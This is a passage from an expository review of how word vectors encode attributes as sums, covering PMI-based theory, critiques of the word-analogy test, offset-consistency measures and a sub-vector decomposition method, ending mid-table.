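In the logarithms, *king* − *man* and *queen* − *woman* are both (−2, −2, 2, 2). In M, *king* − *man* is (−1.6, −0.8, 1.6, 0.8) and *queen* − *woman* is (−0.8, −1.6, 0.8, 1.6). Both tables represent the same data, so the attributes act independently in both, but the four words form an exact parallelogram only in the logarithms.

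The reason is that the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log M(i, j) = log F₁ + log F₂ + … + log F_d

Each word's row in log M is therefore the sum of d component rows, one for each of its attribute values, and words with the same value share that value's component row. In this model, the linear-composition hypothesis holds exactly, with no interaction between attributes, however strong or weak each attribute is.

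Short vectors can represent this table. When a and b are either +1 or −1, we can write any log F as δ + η(a + b) + γab, where δ, η and γ are fixed numbers for that attribute. So every row of log M combines one constant pattern with d attribute patterns, and the rank of log M, the number of independent patterns it contains, is at most d + 1. In the example, every bracketed number is −0.41, plus or minus 1 for royalty and plus or minus 0.5 for gender. With eight attributes, the table has 256 possible words and 65,536 cells, but the rank of log M is at most nine.

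### Why log M works better than M

M needs more patterns. With a and b for the royalty and gender of one word and a′ and b′ for those of another, multiplying out the two factors gives:

(1 + 0.6aa′)(1 + bb′/3) = 1 + 0.6aa′ + 0.33bb′ + 0.2(aa′bb′)

The last term depends on the product of royalty and gender, so it is an interaction. To reproduce M exactly, each word needs the vector (1, 0.77a, 0.58b, 0.45ab), where the multipliers are the square roots of the strengths 0.6, 0.33 and 0.2.

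Shorter vectors keep only the strongest patterns (the top eigenvectors). With two entries, the vectors contain royalty but not gender, so *king* and *queen* coincide. With three, they also contain gender, and the four words form a perfect parallelogram. With all four, they also contain the product, and the cosine between *king* − *man* and *queen* − *woman* is only 0.5.

Stopping at the right length works if all attributes are about equally strong, but it can fail when their strengths differ. Suppose three attributes have strengths 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The product of the first two has strength 0.72, so it enters the vectors long before the third attribute does, and no length gives us all three attributes without any products. Using log M avoids the problem entirely.

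Korchinski and colleagues checked this on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a standard set of 19,544 analogy questions in 13 families. They added 0.01 to M before taking logarithms, because many word pairs never occur together. Vectors built from log M did better than vectors built from M, and their accuracy leveled off as the number of dimensions grew. Some families needed more dimensions than others, as the model predicts for attributes of different strengths.

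Real vocabularies don't contain a word for every combination of attributes, and real counts are noisy. A simulation with 12 attributes included both problems by keeping only 15% of the 4,096 possible words and multiplying the remaining cells by random noise. Analogies still worked very well once the vectors had at least 12 entries. The strength of the attribute patterns grows in proportion to the number of words, while that of random noise grows only with its square root, so in a large vocabulary the attribute patterns are much stronger than the noise. Very long vectors do worse because they also include noise patterns.

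This robustness applies to noise that is independent from cell to cell. If being both royal and female changed a word's contexts in the same way for *queen*, *princess* and *duchess*, the effect would form its own pattern, which a larger vocabulary would strengthen too. The Wikipedia checks test overall behavior, so they do not establish that the factors multiply for each attribute. Korchinski and colleagues note that the model also ignores that words such as *bank* have several meanings and that some attributes form hierarchies. They extended the model to attributes that can be neutral, as gender is for *table*, and found that the structure behind analogies survives with small corrections.

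### Analogies without their defining pairs

Word vectors can apparently encode gender without sentences that mention *king* and *queen* together. In 2020, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos deleted from the corpus all sentences that contained both words of such a pair, and the analogies still held.

This is expected in the binary-attribute model. With eight attributes, 128 pairs of words differ only in gender, and they fill 256 of the 65,536 cells of the PMI table, or 0.4%. Blanking those cells hardly changes the gender pattern, because every female word has raised counts with all other female words and lowered counts with male ones. Korchinski and colleagues tested the equivalent on Wikipedia data by setting the cells of each family's pairs to zero, and accuracy fell only slightly. *Queen* gets its female component mainly from the thousands of other words around it, of which *king* is only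 one.

### What training actually reaches

The theory so far describes ideal vectors that reproduce PMI, but real training stops far short of them, and this affects how well the vectors solve analogies. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, built 200-entry vectors from 2 billion words of Wikipedia in several ways. Word2vec answered 68.0% of the analogy questions correctly, while vectors fitted directly to the PMI table by least squares answered 8.4%. PMI is very negative for pairs that rarely occur together, and least squares wastes most of the vectors' capacity on fitting those values.

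Karkada and colleagues therefore approximated the word2vec objective itself, for the small dot products with which training begins. With suitable weights on the word pairs, the approximate objective has an exact solution. The vectors then reproduce the strongest patterns in a table with the entries 2(M − 1) / (M + 1), which stay close to log M for moderate values and level off for extreme ones:

| M | Natural log of M | 2(M − 1) / (M + 1) |
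|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | −2 |
| 1/4 | −1.39 | −1.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 1.96 |

Vectors built from this table answered 66.3% of the questions, nearly as many as word2vec. But because the formula only resembles a logarithm, it doesn't turn products into exact sums. In the four-word example, the interaction in each column is 0.11, compared with 0.8 for M and 0 for log M. By this account, word2vec vectors would be only approximately additive even if every attribute acted independently.

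The solution also shows that training learns the patterns one at a time, strongest first, and that the time each one takes is roughly inversely proportional to its strength. The first three patterns in the Wikipedia vectors correspond to the broad topics of biography, government and geography. Patterns around the hundredth no longer have an obvious meaning.

A relation such as past tense doesn't have a pattern of its own. Karkada and colleagues took about 30 word pairs per relation and found that the offsets within a relation behave like one shared vector plus random noise. Most of the shared vector comes from a handful of strong patterns. For offsets like *went* − *going*, many of these patterns relate to history or change over time. As training adds patterns, the shared vector first grows faster than the noise, then more slowly.

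Analogy accuracy can stay high even then, because adding patterns also moves words further apart. *Tokyo* may remain the nearest word to *Japan* + *Paris* − *France* even though it is now further from that sum.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive how parallel two offsets become in simple networks with two binary attributes. If v is the strength of the interaction divided by the strength of the attribute, the cosine between the attribute's two offsets is:

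cosine = (1 − v) / (1 + v)

In the four-entry vectors built from M, the interaction is a third as strong as royalty, which gives the cosine of 0.5 found above. Yang and colleagues also show that, after training, this cosine reaches 1 only if the interaction is absent from the network's inputs or from the outputs it has to produce. If v is 1/4 in both, the cosine settles at 0.6. Their networks classify shapes and colors instead of reading text, but their result gives a reason why offsets might be clearly aligned and still far from parallel.

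Large language models learn by predicting the next word, and the theory for them is less direct. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) studies an idealized model in which the vector for each context can be set freely. Training makes the vectors reflect a table that records only whether a word ever follows a given context, and the model again learns the strongest patterns first. In a small artificial corpus about organisms, the strongest pattern separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. The table doesn't contain the logarithm of a ratio, so the argument that independent factors produce exact sums doesn't apply to it.

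### Attributes that vary by degree

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) extend the theory from yes-or-no attributes to continuous ones, such as the time of year. How often two months occur together in Wikipedia depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar. The researchers prove that such a regularity arranges the month vectors in a loop, and that the vectors' two strongest patterns of variation form a circle. They found this circle both in word embeddings and inside large language models. Historical years, which don't repeat, form an open curve.

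When the vectors for the months lie on a circle, no single component vector can represent "one month later", because the steps from January to February and from July to August point in opposite directions. The months can still share a component for being months, which corresponds to the center of the circle. Each month's position relative to the center is also a weighted sum of two season vectors, with weights that change gradually through the year. Addition therefore still works for attributes like this one, but a table of zeros and ones can't describe the weights.

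The months also form a circle without data on how they pair with each other. Karkada and colleagues blanked every cell that paired two months in a table of 25,000 words, then built vectors with 1,000 entries. Eleven months still formed a circle in the right order (they left out *May* because it is also a verb). Words such as *ski*, *beach* and *hurricane* are seasonal too, and a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, while the numbers from *one* to *seventeen* were not enough.

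Word vectors should thus be close to sums if each attribute changes a word's contexts by its own factor, whatever the word's other attributes are. Mathematics alone can't show whether English works that way. The use of *queen* near *bee* is one exception, and measuring real vectors is the only way to find out how large the combined effect of such exceptions is.

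## Do offsets between paired words agree?

If "plural" is a single component vector, every plural noun minus its singular should give the same offset. *Cats* − *cat*, *dogs* − *dog* and *wives* − *wife* would all equal the plural component minus the singular one, because the components the two words share cancel. Checking whether these offsets agree is the oldest test of the linear-composition hypothesis, but for years researchers mostly did it indirectly, by testing whether adding the offset from one pair to the first word of another pair gave the second word.

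### The analogy task

An analogy question gives one complete pair and the first word of a second, as in "*debug* is to *debugging* as *scream* is to what?" The program adds the offset *debugging* − *debug* to *scream* and returns the word nearest to the sum by cosine, excluding the words in the question.

Most studies use the Google test set (Mikolov et al., 2013), which has 19,544 questions in 14 categories, such as capitals, currencies, plurals and past tenses. Each category has 20 to 70 word pairs, and each question combines two of them. The largest category, on capitals, has 4,524 questions, while the one on gender has only 506, so an overall score depends heavily on geography. In *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) found that GloVe answered 79.6% of all questions correctly but averaged only 67.8% over the 14 categories.

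### Scoring rules

The rule just described is the plain offset rule. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that when all vectors have length 1, it picks the word x with the highest value of:

cos(x, scream) + cos(x, debugging) − cos(x, debug)

So the program is looking for a word that resembles *scream* and *debugging* but not *debug*, and one large similarity can outweigh the other two. For "*London* is to *England* as *Baghdad* is to what?", Levy and Goldberg got these cosines from PMI vectors with the negative values set to zero:

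| Candidate | Baghdad | England | London | Plain offset | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.244 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Iraq | 0.206 | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

The plain rule returns *Mosul* because it is very close to *Baghdad*, even though it is hardly like *England*. The multiplicative rule multiplies the first two cosines and divides by the third (plus 0.001, to avoid dividing by zero), and it returns *Iraq*. On the Google set, this rule raised accuracy from 62.7% to 66.7% for skip-gram vectors and from 45.1% to 68.2% for the PMI vectors. The PMI vectors are computed directly from counts, without training, so the relations must already be present in the statistics of the text.

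An offset from a single pair includes the peculiarities of its two words. For example, *queen* appears in many contexts where *king* does not, because Queen is also a band. Drozd and colleagues therefore proposed the averaged offset, which takes the average vector of all the second words in a relation, subtracts the average of all the first words, and adds the result to the start word. The pair being tested is left out of the averages, so this is a form of held-out prediction. It is also closer to the hypothesis than the plain rule, because it estimates one component vector from many words. For skip-gram, it raised average accuracy over the Google categories from 66.6% to 78.3%.

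Levy and Goldberg also tried a rule that uses only direction. It picks the word whose offset from the start word is most nearly parallel to the known offset, regardless of distance. With this rule, skip-gram's accuracy on the Google set fell from 62.7% to 14.5%. Many words that aren't royal lie in roughly the female direction from *king*, and the rule doesn't rank the royal ones higher. It did better than the plain rule, by 44.8% to 38.5%, on a different test that only required ranking a short list of related pairs. The drop on the Google set suggests that much of the plain rule's success comes from the answer being near the start word.

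### Right answers without the offset

*Debug* and *debugging* have similar vectors, so adding their offset to *scream* may not move it very far. The nearest permitted word could then be the nearest neighbor of *scream*, which may well be *screaming*. In that case the answer is correct regardless of the offset's direction.

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how often this happens by comparing the plain rule with rules that leave out part of the question. With skip-gram vectors trained on a window of five words, the average accuracies were:

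| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain offset: *scream* + *debugging* − *debug* | 60% |
| Ignore the first word: *scream* + *debugging* | 31% |
| Nearest neighbor of *scream* | 24% |

For plural nouns, choosing the nearest neighbor without using the offset gave the right answer 70% of the time. Subtracting the offset, which should lead away from the plural, was still right 45% of the time. A high score on plurals is therefore poor evidence for a plural component. For superlatives, the baselines did badly and adding the offset improved accuracy considerably.

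When Linzen allowed the words in the question as answers, the program returned the start word 93% of the time and the second word of the complete pair another 5%. He acknowledges that a person would also rule these words out, but excluding them means that the program's success depends partly on a built-in rule and not only on the arrangement of the vectors.

Reversing the questions, for example to go from *screaming* to *scream*, changes only the signs of the offsets, so accuracy should stay the same if the test measures only how well offsets agree. Instead, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, and from 90% to 53% for common capitals. It also fell from 69% to 17% for American cities and their states, which is less surprising because a state has many cities. Across categories, the changes in accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with the changes in the nearest-neighbor baseline.

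Comparing scores with a baseline can also reverse the ranking of different vectors. Skip-gram with a two-word window had the lowest score of Linzen's three versions, 53%, but it gave the best evidence of consistent offsets because it beat the nearest-neighbor baseline by 42 points. With a ten-word window, it scored 58% but beat the baseline by only 33 points.

Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, found the same problem in GloVe vectors on the Google set:

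| Entries per vector | Question words excluded | Question words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 33.5% |
| 300 | 71.9% | 19.4% |

Longer vectors steadily improved the usual score, but the 300-entry vectors scored lowest on the stricter test. When the program returned a word from the question, it was the start word 99% of the time.

Schluter also warns against the familiar diagrams in which lines from countries to capitals run parallel. To draw them, people project the vectors onto the two directions in which they vary most. If countries and capitals form two separate clusters, the projection will separate them, and lines between them will look roughly parallel even if the pairs don't match.

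Schluter's more fundamental objection is that learning from context gives words like *Dane* and *Frenchman* similar vectors, but gives no reason for *Dane* to have the same position relative to *Danish* as *Frenchman* has to *French*, so any match would be more or less chance. This goes too far, because the ratio condition provides a reason. If a relation changes the probabilities of context words by the same factors in every pair, the offsets will match. The analogy test should have settled whether real relations do this.

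### How nearness and irregular offsets interact

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found that with GloVe and word2vec vectors, the plain offset became less accurate as the distance between the start word and the answer grew. The multiplicative rule had the same weakness.

The choice of offset matters as well as nearness. Rogers and colleagues tried to get from *marry* to *remarry* with ten different offsets, each from a verb to the same verb with *re-*. Only *reapply* − *apply* succeeded. *Retell* − *tell* led to *betrothed*, *reacquire* − *acquire* to *fiancée*, three others to *marries*, and three more to *marrying*. The distance from *marry* to *remarry* is the same in all ten questions, so the differences must come from the offsets. The margins were often tiny. With *reengage* − *engage*, for example, the wrong answer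 *eloped* had a cosine of 0.52 and *remarry* had 0.51.

Excluding the question words can also make a question impossible to answer correctly. The answer to "*snow* is to *white* as *sugar* is to what?" is *white*, which the program is not allowed to return.

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, worked out how parallel two offsets must be for the answer to beat the start word when both are allowed. For vectors of length 1, the dot product of the two offsets must exceed 1 minus the cosine between the start word and the answer. This threshold equals half the squared length of the offset from the start word to the answer. If the two offsets are equally long, the cosine between them must be above 0.5, so they must point within 60 degrees of each other.

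The stricter analogy test is demanding in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Two unrelated directions there are usually almost at right angles, with a cosine near zero, so a consistent cosine of 0.3 between offsets would be strong evidence that they share something. Offsets with that level of agreement would still fail the stricter test. That test is too hard and the usual one is too easy, because neither measures agreement directly.

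### Differences between kinds of relation

The Google set covers few kinds of relation, and Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based detection of morphological and semantic relations with word embeddings*, introduced a broader collection, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, ten relations for each of four types. GloVe's accuracy fell from 80.4% on the Google set to 28.5% on BATS. Drozd and colleagues give these results by type for skip-gram:

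| Type | Examples | Plain offset | Averaged offset | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | *student : students*, *follow : followed* | 61.0% | 69.8% | 87.2% |
| Encyclopedic | *Athens : Greece*, *dog : bark* | 26.5% | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Derivation | *mad : madness*, *create : recreate* | 11.2% | 15.2% | 45.6% |
| Lexical | *sofa : couch*, *clean : dirty* | 9.1% | 9.6% | 15.4% |

The last column shows results for a method that uses a classifier instead of an offset. The method trains the classifier to recognize the kind of word the answer should be, such as a noun in *-ness*, then multiplies the classifier's probability by the candidate's similarity to the start word. For derivation, this is four times as accurate as the plain offset. The vectors can therefore contain the information needed to find the answer even when the offset score is low. The classifier helps least with lexical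 relations because the answers to synonym questions, such as *cry*, *automobile* and *faithful*, have no common class.

English may also make inflection look easier than it is. With vectors compressed from PMI tables, Drozd and colleagues got 44.0% on English inflection using the plain offset but only 18.0% on Russian noun cases, where the classifier reached 43.1%. A Russian noun has more forms, so each form occurs less often in the same amount of text, and many forms have very similar vectors.

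BATS alone doesn't separate a good offset from a near neighbor. Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov (2017), in *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality*, combined it with three other collections, giving 152,251 questions, and added a baseline to each one. They ranked the answer among the neighbors of the start word and among those of the second word in the complete pair, and kept the better rank. Then they compared it with the answer's rank under the plain offset. Their score is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, averaged over questions. Some categories look like this:

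| Relation | Neighbors only | Plain offset | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun to plural (Google) | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| Verb to *-s* form (BATS) | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Country to capital (BATS) | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Male to female (Google) | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.32 |

The offset gives plurals and *-s* forms of verbs the same score, but for the verbs most of that score is a real gain. The average gain was 0.42 for relations involving names of people and places, 0.35 for inflection and 0.11 for derivation. It was zero for the other lexical relations, and the only clear exception was male–female pairs, which include the famous *king* and *queen* example.

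Finley and colleagues suggest that an offset works when only a few context words distinguish the paired words. *Hot* and *hotter* differ mainly in the grammatical words around them. Gender behaves partly like grammar because it affects which pronouns appear nearby. Derivation has less regular effects. *Recruitment* is the act of recruiting, but a *government* is usually a body that governs. Endings that mainly change the part of speech, such as *-ly* and *-ness*, gained more than *re-* or *-less*, which also add meaning. This is close to what the ratio condition predicts, although Finley and colleagues did not check it by counting the distinguishing context words.

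### Sorting offsets without analogy questions

If offsets agree, a program should be able to group word pairs by relation using only their offsets. *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues, 2015) tested this on 12,458 word pairs from 15 relations. Its method doesn't search for a missing word, so a near neighbor can't supply the answer.

A clustering program first grouped the offsets without using the relation labels. A score for each relation measured how widely its pairs were scattered over the clusters, with 0 meaning that all the pairs were in one cluster. With word2vec vectors, the score was 0.05 for the *-s* form of verbs, 0.07 for plurals and 0.09 for past tenses. It was 0.32 for *re-* verbs, 0.40 for parts and wholes, and 0.44 for general and specific terms such as *animal* and *dog*. One cluster contained about 90% of the pairs for the *-s*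 form.

Many of the exceptions were ambiguous words. *Studies* and *runs* are also plural nouns, and *saw* is a tool as well as the past tense of *see*. Some clusters reflected only one word of the pair. Pairs for collective nouns, such as *army* and *ants*, clustered with other pairs whose second word was an animal. Offsets for parts and wholes split by topic into weapons, vehicles and dwellings. In these cases, the two words don't contain the rest of the meaning equally, so subtracting one vector from the other doesn't cancel it.

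Vylomova and colleagues then trained classifiers to recognize nine of the relations. When every test pair belonged to one of the nine, a classifier scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and recall. But it could have done this by recognizing only the kinds of words in each pair. To check, they added an equal number of random pairs, and the classifiers accepted many of them. For example, *turn* and *took* were accepted as a present tense and its past tense. Such a classifier has learned that a present-tense verb comes first and a past-tense verb second, but not that both must be forms of the same verb.

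The remedy was to train with false pairs as well. Some were true pairs in reverse order, and others combined a first word with a second word from a different pair in the same relation. The effect on precision (the share of accepted pairs that are correct) and recall (the share of true pairs that the classifier accepts) depended on the relation:

| Relation | Precision without false pairs | Precision with false pairs | Recall without | Recall with |
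|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun to plural | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Verb to past tense | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Verb to *-s* form | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Whole to part | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Verb to *re-* verb | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

Precision was high for plurals and past tenses, even without false pairs. For parts and wholes, nearly all of the apparent success on mixed data had come from recognizing kinds of words. The *re-* verbs remained difficult because the two words in a pair often occur in different settings. For example, *entry* appears in text about competitions and schools, while *reentry* appears in text about space travel.

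A classifier can also memorize words. If *animal* is the first word in many training pairs, it may accept any pair that starts with *animal*. When Vylomova and colleagues trained and tested on pairs with no words in common, the classifiers trained with false pairs kept most of their precision but had much lower recall. These classifiers could also draw curved boundaries between relations, so their success shows that offsets contain information about a relation but doesn't show that the relation has a single component vector. The clusters are more direct evidence of a single vector.

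### True pairs against shuffled pairs

Fournier and colleagues measured agreement directly by averaging the cosines between all pairs of offsets within each BATS relation. They then shuffled the second words, so that *France* might go with *Beijing* and *China* with *Paris*, and recomputed the cosines.

The shuffled pairs are necessary because offsets between any two groups of words can be somewhat parallel even when the words are paired at random. If countries are in one region of the space and capitals in another, an offset from any country to any capital points roughly the same way. The hypothesis predicts that true offsets are more parallel than shuffled ones. If *Paris* and *France* share a French component, it cancels in *Paris* − *France*, leaving only the difference between capital and country. *Paris* − *China* also contains the French component minus the Chinese one, which makes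 it less like the other offsets.

Their pairing consistency score is the probability that a cosine between two true offsets is higher than a cosine between two shuffled ones. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every true cosine is higher than every shuffled one. For word2vec, the averages were:

| Type | Mean cosine, true pairs | Mean cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
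| Inflection | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexical | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Inflectional offsets pass the test clearly, and derivational offsets pass it moderately. Encyclopedic offsets are more parallel than derivational ones, but so are their shuffled versions, so most of the agreement comes from the two groups of words and not from how the words are paired. Offsets between deliberately mismatched encyclopedic categories were even more parallel, at 0.260. The encyclopedic result seems to conflict with the large gains that Finley and colleagues found for capitals. However, the encyclopedic type in BATS also includes animal sounds and the colors of things, and an average over ten relations can hide a few that work well.

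The result for inflection is a good reply to critics of the analogy test because it shows regularity that is real but too weak for a stricter version of the test. When the question words were allowed as answers, word2vec's accuracy on the same relations fell from 68.6% to 9.9%. That version requires a mean cosine of about 0.5, and the mean for inflection was 0.295. Fournier and Dunbar likewise argued later that the regularities exist but that the standard analogy test is not a useful measure of them.

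The direct measure also changes which vectors look best. ConceptNet Numberbatch, which combines text with a database of general knowledge, got 36.0% of the inflection analogies right, about half of word2vec's score, but its pairing consistency was the highest of the six sets of vectors, at 0.924. GloVe was close to word2vec, at 0.860, and the token embeddings of the language models BERT and GPT-2 were also above chance.

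If each offset is one common vector plus unrelated noise, the mean cosine between offsets is roughly the common vector's share of the squared length. For inflection this share is about 30%, and the other 70% is specific to each pair. Averaging helps because the common part stays while the noise largely cancels. By a formula that Fournier and colleagues derive, the average direction of 50 such offsets has a cosine of about 0.56 with the individual offsets. Part of this is automatic because each offset contributes to the average, and even 50 unrelated offsets would give 0.14.

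Some of the remaining 70% could be interaction rather than noise. For example, the plural offset might differ systematically between kinds of noun, which a single average per relation can't detect. So the measurements support a shared component for inflection, but they are far from showing that every plural differs from its singular by the same vector.

### Re-tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has kept the analogy task but often reports more than one score. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025), for example, compares many embedding models using several scoring rules, including two that rely only on similarity to the words in the question. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a review, reports that models still generally do worse on purely semantic analogies than on grammatical ones. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*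 (2026) repeats Linzen's objection and calls the success of vector arithmetic on word analogies "somewhat fragile".

Embeddings with one fixed vector per word can still outperform vectors from newer models on analogy tests. *A Comparative Analysis of Static Word Embeddings for Hungarian* (2025) compared them with vectors extracted from BERT-type language models. The fixed vectors scored higher in 10 of 14 analogy categories, the BERT-type vectors scored higher in three, and the two tied in one.

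Comparing offsets directly requires many pairs for each relation, which can be hard to find. *[b] = [d]* (2026), a study of vector arithmetic in speech models, calls direct comparison the more robust method but uses analogy questions for its main results. Few pairs of speech sounds differ in only one feature, such as voicing, and on one collection of recordings direct comparison would have kept only 36 of 236 analogies.

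## Splitting vectors by contrasting words

Computing offsets requires word pairs that someone has already matched, such as *cat* with *cats*. Hanselowski and Gurevych wanted to find what the vectors of any set of words have in common, without a dictionary or a list of attributes. Their method compares the vectors and splits each one into a root, which the whole set shares, and a branch, which is specific to that word. They call these component vectors sub-vectors.

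### The argument from training

Each step of skip-gram training changes a word's vector by adding or subtracting a multiple of another vector. For a target word w, there are two kinds of step:

true pair: w becomes w + η(1 − p)c

noise word: w becomes w − ηpn

Here c is the context vector of a real neighbor, n is the context vector of a noise word, η is a small number that sets the step size, and p is the program's current estimate of the probability that the pair is real. After training, w is its random starting point plus a weighted sum of the context vectors used in its updates. Month names all occur near dates and years, so their sums share many terms. Hanselowski and Gurevych infer that word vectors are sums with shared parts.

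Each training step adds to the word's vector, but this doesn't by itself make the vector a sum over attributes, because how much a context adds depends on what the vector already contains. If w and c have a dot product of 0, p is 0.5 and the step adds 0.5ηc. If other contexts have already raised the dot product to 2, p is 0.88 and the same step adds only 0.12ηc. So the argument makes shared parts plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that an attribute adds the same vector to every word that has it.

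It also predicts that a word used consistently gets a long vector. *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words* (2015), on which Hanselowski and Gurevych draw, found that more frequent month names have longer vectors, except for *May*. It was much more frequent than the other months but had the shortest vector, as we would expect if its use as a verb pulled it in other directions. *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (2015) created artificial words with the same contexts as a real word but half its frequency, a quarter of its frequency and so on, and their vector lengths still varied with frequency. Length therefore reflects both how often a word occurs and how consistently people use it, which complicates a method that relies on length.

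### When one vector contains another

The "distributional decomposition hypothesis" extends the distributional hypothesis from words to parts of their vectors, so a sub-vector gets its meaning from the words whose vectors contain it. A split is reasonable if it produces meaningful sub-vectors.

This requires a rule for when one vector contains another. Hanselowski and Gurevych count d as a sub-vector of v if

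d · v ≥ |d|²

or, equivalently, if the projection of v onto d points the same way as d and is at least as long. The vector (3, 1) contains (3, 0), because the dot product and the squared length are both 9. It does not contain (5, 0), because 15 is less than 25. The rule also rejects the absurd split of (5.4, 3.4) into (100, −20) and (−94.6, 23.4), since the first part has a dot product of 472 with the word vector and a squared length of 10,400.

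Geometrically, the rule confines d to a ball. Completing the square turns it into

|d − v/2| ≤ |v|/2

so d must lie within half the length of v from the midpoint of v. The ball has v as its diameter, running from the origin to the tip of v. The remainder v − d is exactly as far from the midpoint as d is, on the opposite side. So if d passes the test, v − d passes too, and every split that starts with a valid sub-vector leaves another valid one.

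The ball allows d to point in any direction less than 90 degrees from v, which is half of all directions, as long as d is short enough. In a space with 300 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to v, so a sub-vector in that direction can typically be only about 6% as long as v. A long shared sub-vector is therefore better evidence than a short one, but the definition has no minimum length.

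Requiring sub-vectors to be meaningful does not narrow the choice either. If d passes the test for v, then v contains d, and the definition requires only one such word. One of Hanselowski and Gurevych's examples splits the vector for *relation* into 0.6 times itself and 0.4 times itself. Five words contain the longer part, including *relationship*, *friendship* and *ties*. Seventeen contain the shorter part, including *romance*, *alliance* and *rivalry*. Because both parts point in the same direction, the split does not separate any attributes and only relaxes the standard for counting as similar to *relation*.

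The hypothesis can be tested on the particular sub-vectors that the method picks out. If the hypothesis is right, the words that contain a root should be the words with the corresponding attribute, and few others.

### Computing a root and its branches

For the two vectors (3, 1) and (4, −1), the method works like this:

1. Average the vectors to get a direction. The average is (3.5, 0), which points straight to the right.
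2. Project each vector onto that direction. The projections have lengths 3 and 4.
3. Keep the shorter length. The root is (3, 0), the longest vector in this direction that both words contain.
4. Subtract the root from each word. The branches are (0, 1) and (1, −1).

The same steps work for any number of words, with the shortest projection setting the length of the root.

The rule that the shared part points in the direction of the average does not follow from the definition of a sub-vector. By that definition, (4, −1) contains all of (3, 1), because their dot product, 11, exceeds the squared length of (3, 1), which is 10. We could therefore call (3, 1) the shared part and leave the first word with no branch.

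When two vectors are equally long, their projections onto the average are equal too, and step 3 shortens nothing. The root is then the average itself, and the branches are

v₁ − (v₁ + v₂)/2 = (v₁ − v₂)/2

v₂ − (v₁ + v₂)/2 = −(v₁ − v₂)/2

For a single pair of equally long vectors, the branches are plus and minus half the offset, so they contain the same information as the offset. For example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) have the root (3, 0), the branches (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the offset (0, 2). The branches also sum to zero, which makes this the centred decomposition that Trager and colleagues proved to be unique.

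When the word vectors have unequal lengths, the branches no longer sum to zero. In the first example, they sum to (1, 0), which points along the root. The branch of the longer vector keeps some of the shared direction, which complicates several of the real examples.

### The children of a root

Hanselowski and Gurevych call all the words that contain a sub-vector its children. For the root (3, 0), the test becomes 3x ≥ 9, where x is a word's first coordinate, so the root's children are all the words with a first coordinate of at least 3. In general, the children of d are the words on the far side of the plane that passes through the tip of d at right angles to d.

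A root is thus a linear classifier, but an unusual one because it uses examples of the category and no counterexamples. The average of the examples determines the direction of the plane, and the least typical example determines its position. One odd word on the list can therefore move the plane toward the origin and let in many words that don't belong.

Which side of the plane a word falls on also depends on the length of its vector. A word at (2.5, 0) points in the same direction as the root (3, 0) but is too short to be a child. A word at (3.2, 4) is a child even though its cosine with the root is only 0.62. Scaling all vectors to length 1 would remove this effect, because the test would then compare the cosine with a fixed threshold, the length of the root. However, Hanselowski and Gurevych left the word2vec vectors at their original lengths for their analysis of word relations. They used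 the 11,000 highest-ranked words and omitted multiword expressions.

### Months, tenses and gender

The months give the cleanest result. The root of *November*, *December*, *September* and *May* is enough to recover the other eight. The root of all twelve has only those twelve words as children, so no other word in the vocabulary lies beyond its plane. This is good evidence that the month names share a sizable component, including *May*, even though it is also a verb.

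Yet the word *months* is not one of the children. Its vector is longer than the root (2.401 versus 2.084), and subtracting the root from it leaves a vector whose neighbors include *weeks*, *years* and *decades*. Hanselowski and Gurevych explain that *months* also belongs with other units of time, while *January* does not. The component shared by a category's members thus differs from the vector of the word that names the category. Trager and colleagues later found the same when they compared ideal words with real ones.

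Hanselowski and Gurevych contrast *walk* with *walked* and *dog* with *dogs*, and identify the resulting branches with tense and number. The categories they derived for plurals, comparatives and superlatives were incomplete.

*Man* and *woman* are more complicated:

| Sub-vector | Number of children | Some of the children |
|---|---|---|
| Root of *man* and *woman* | 2 | *man*, *woman* |
| Branch of *man* | 4 | *man*, *guys*, *guy*, *Man* |
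| Branch of *woman* | 46 | *her*, *she*, *women*, *child*, *mother*, *husband* |
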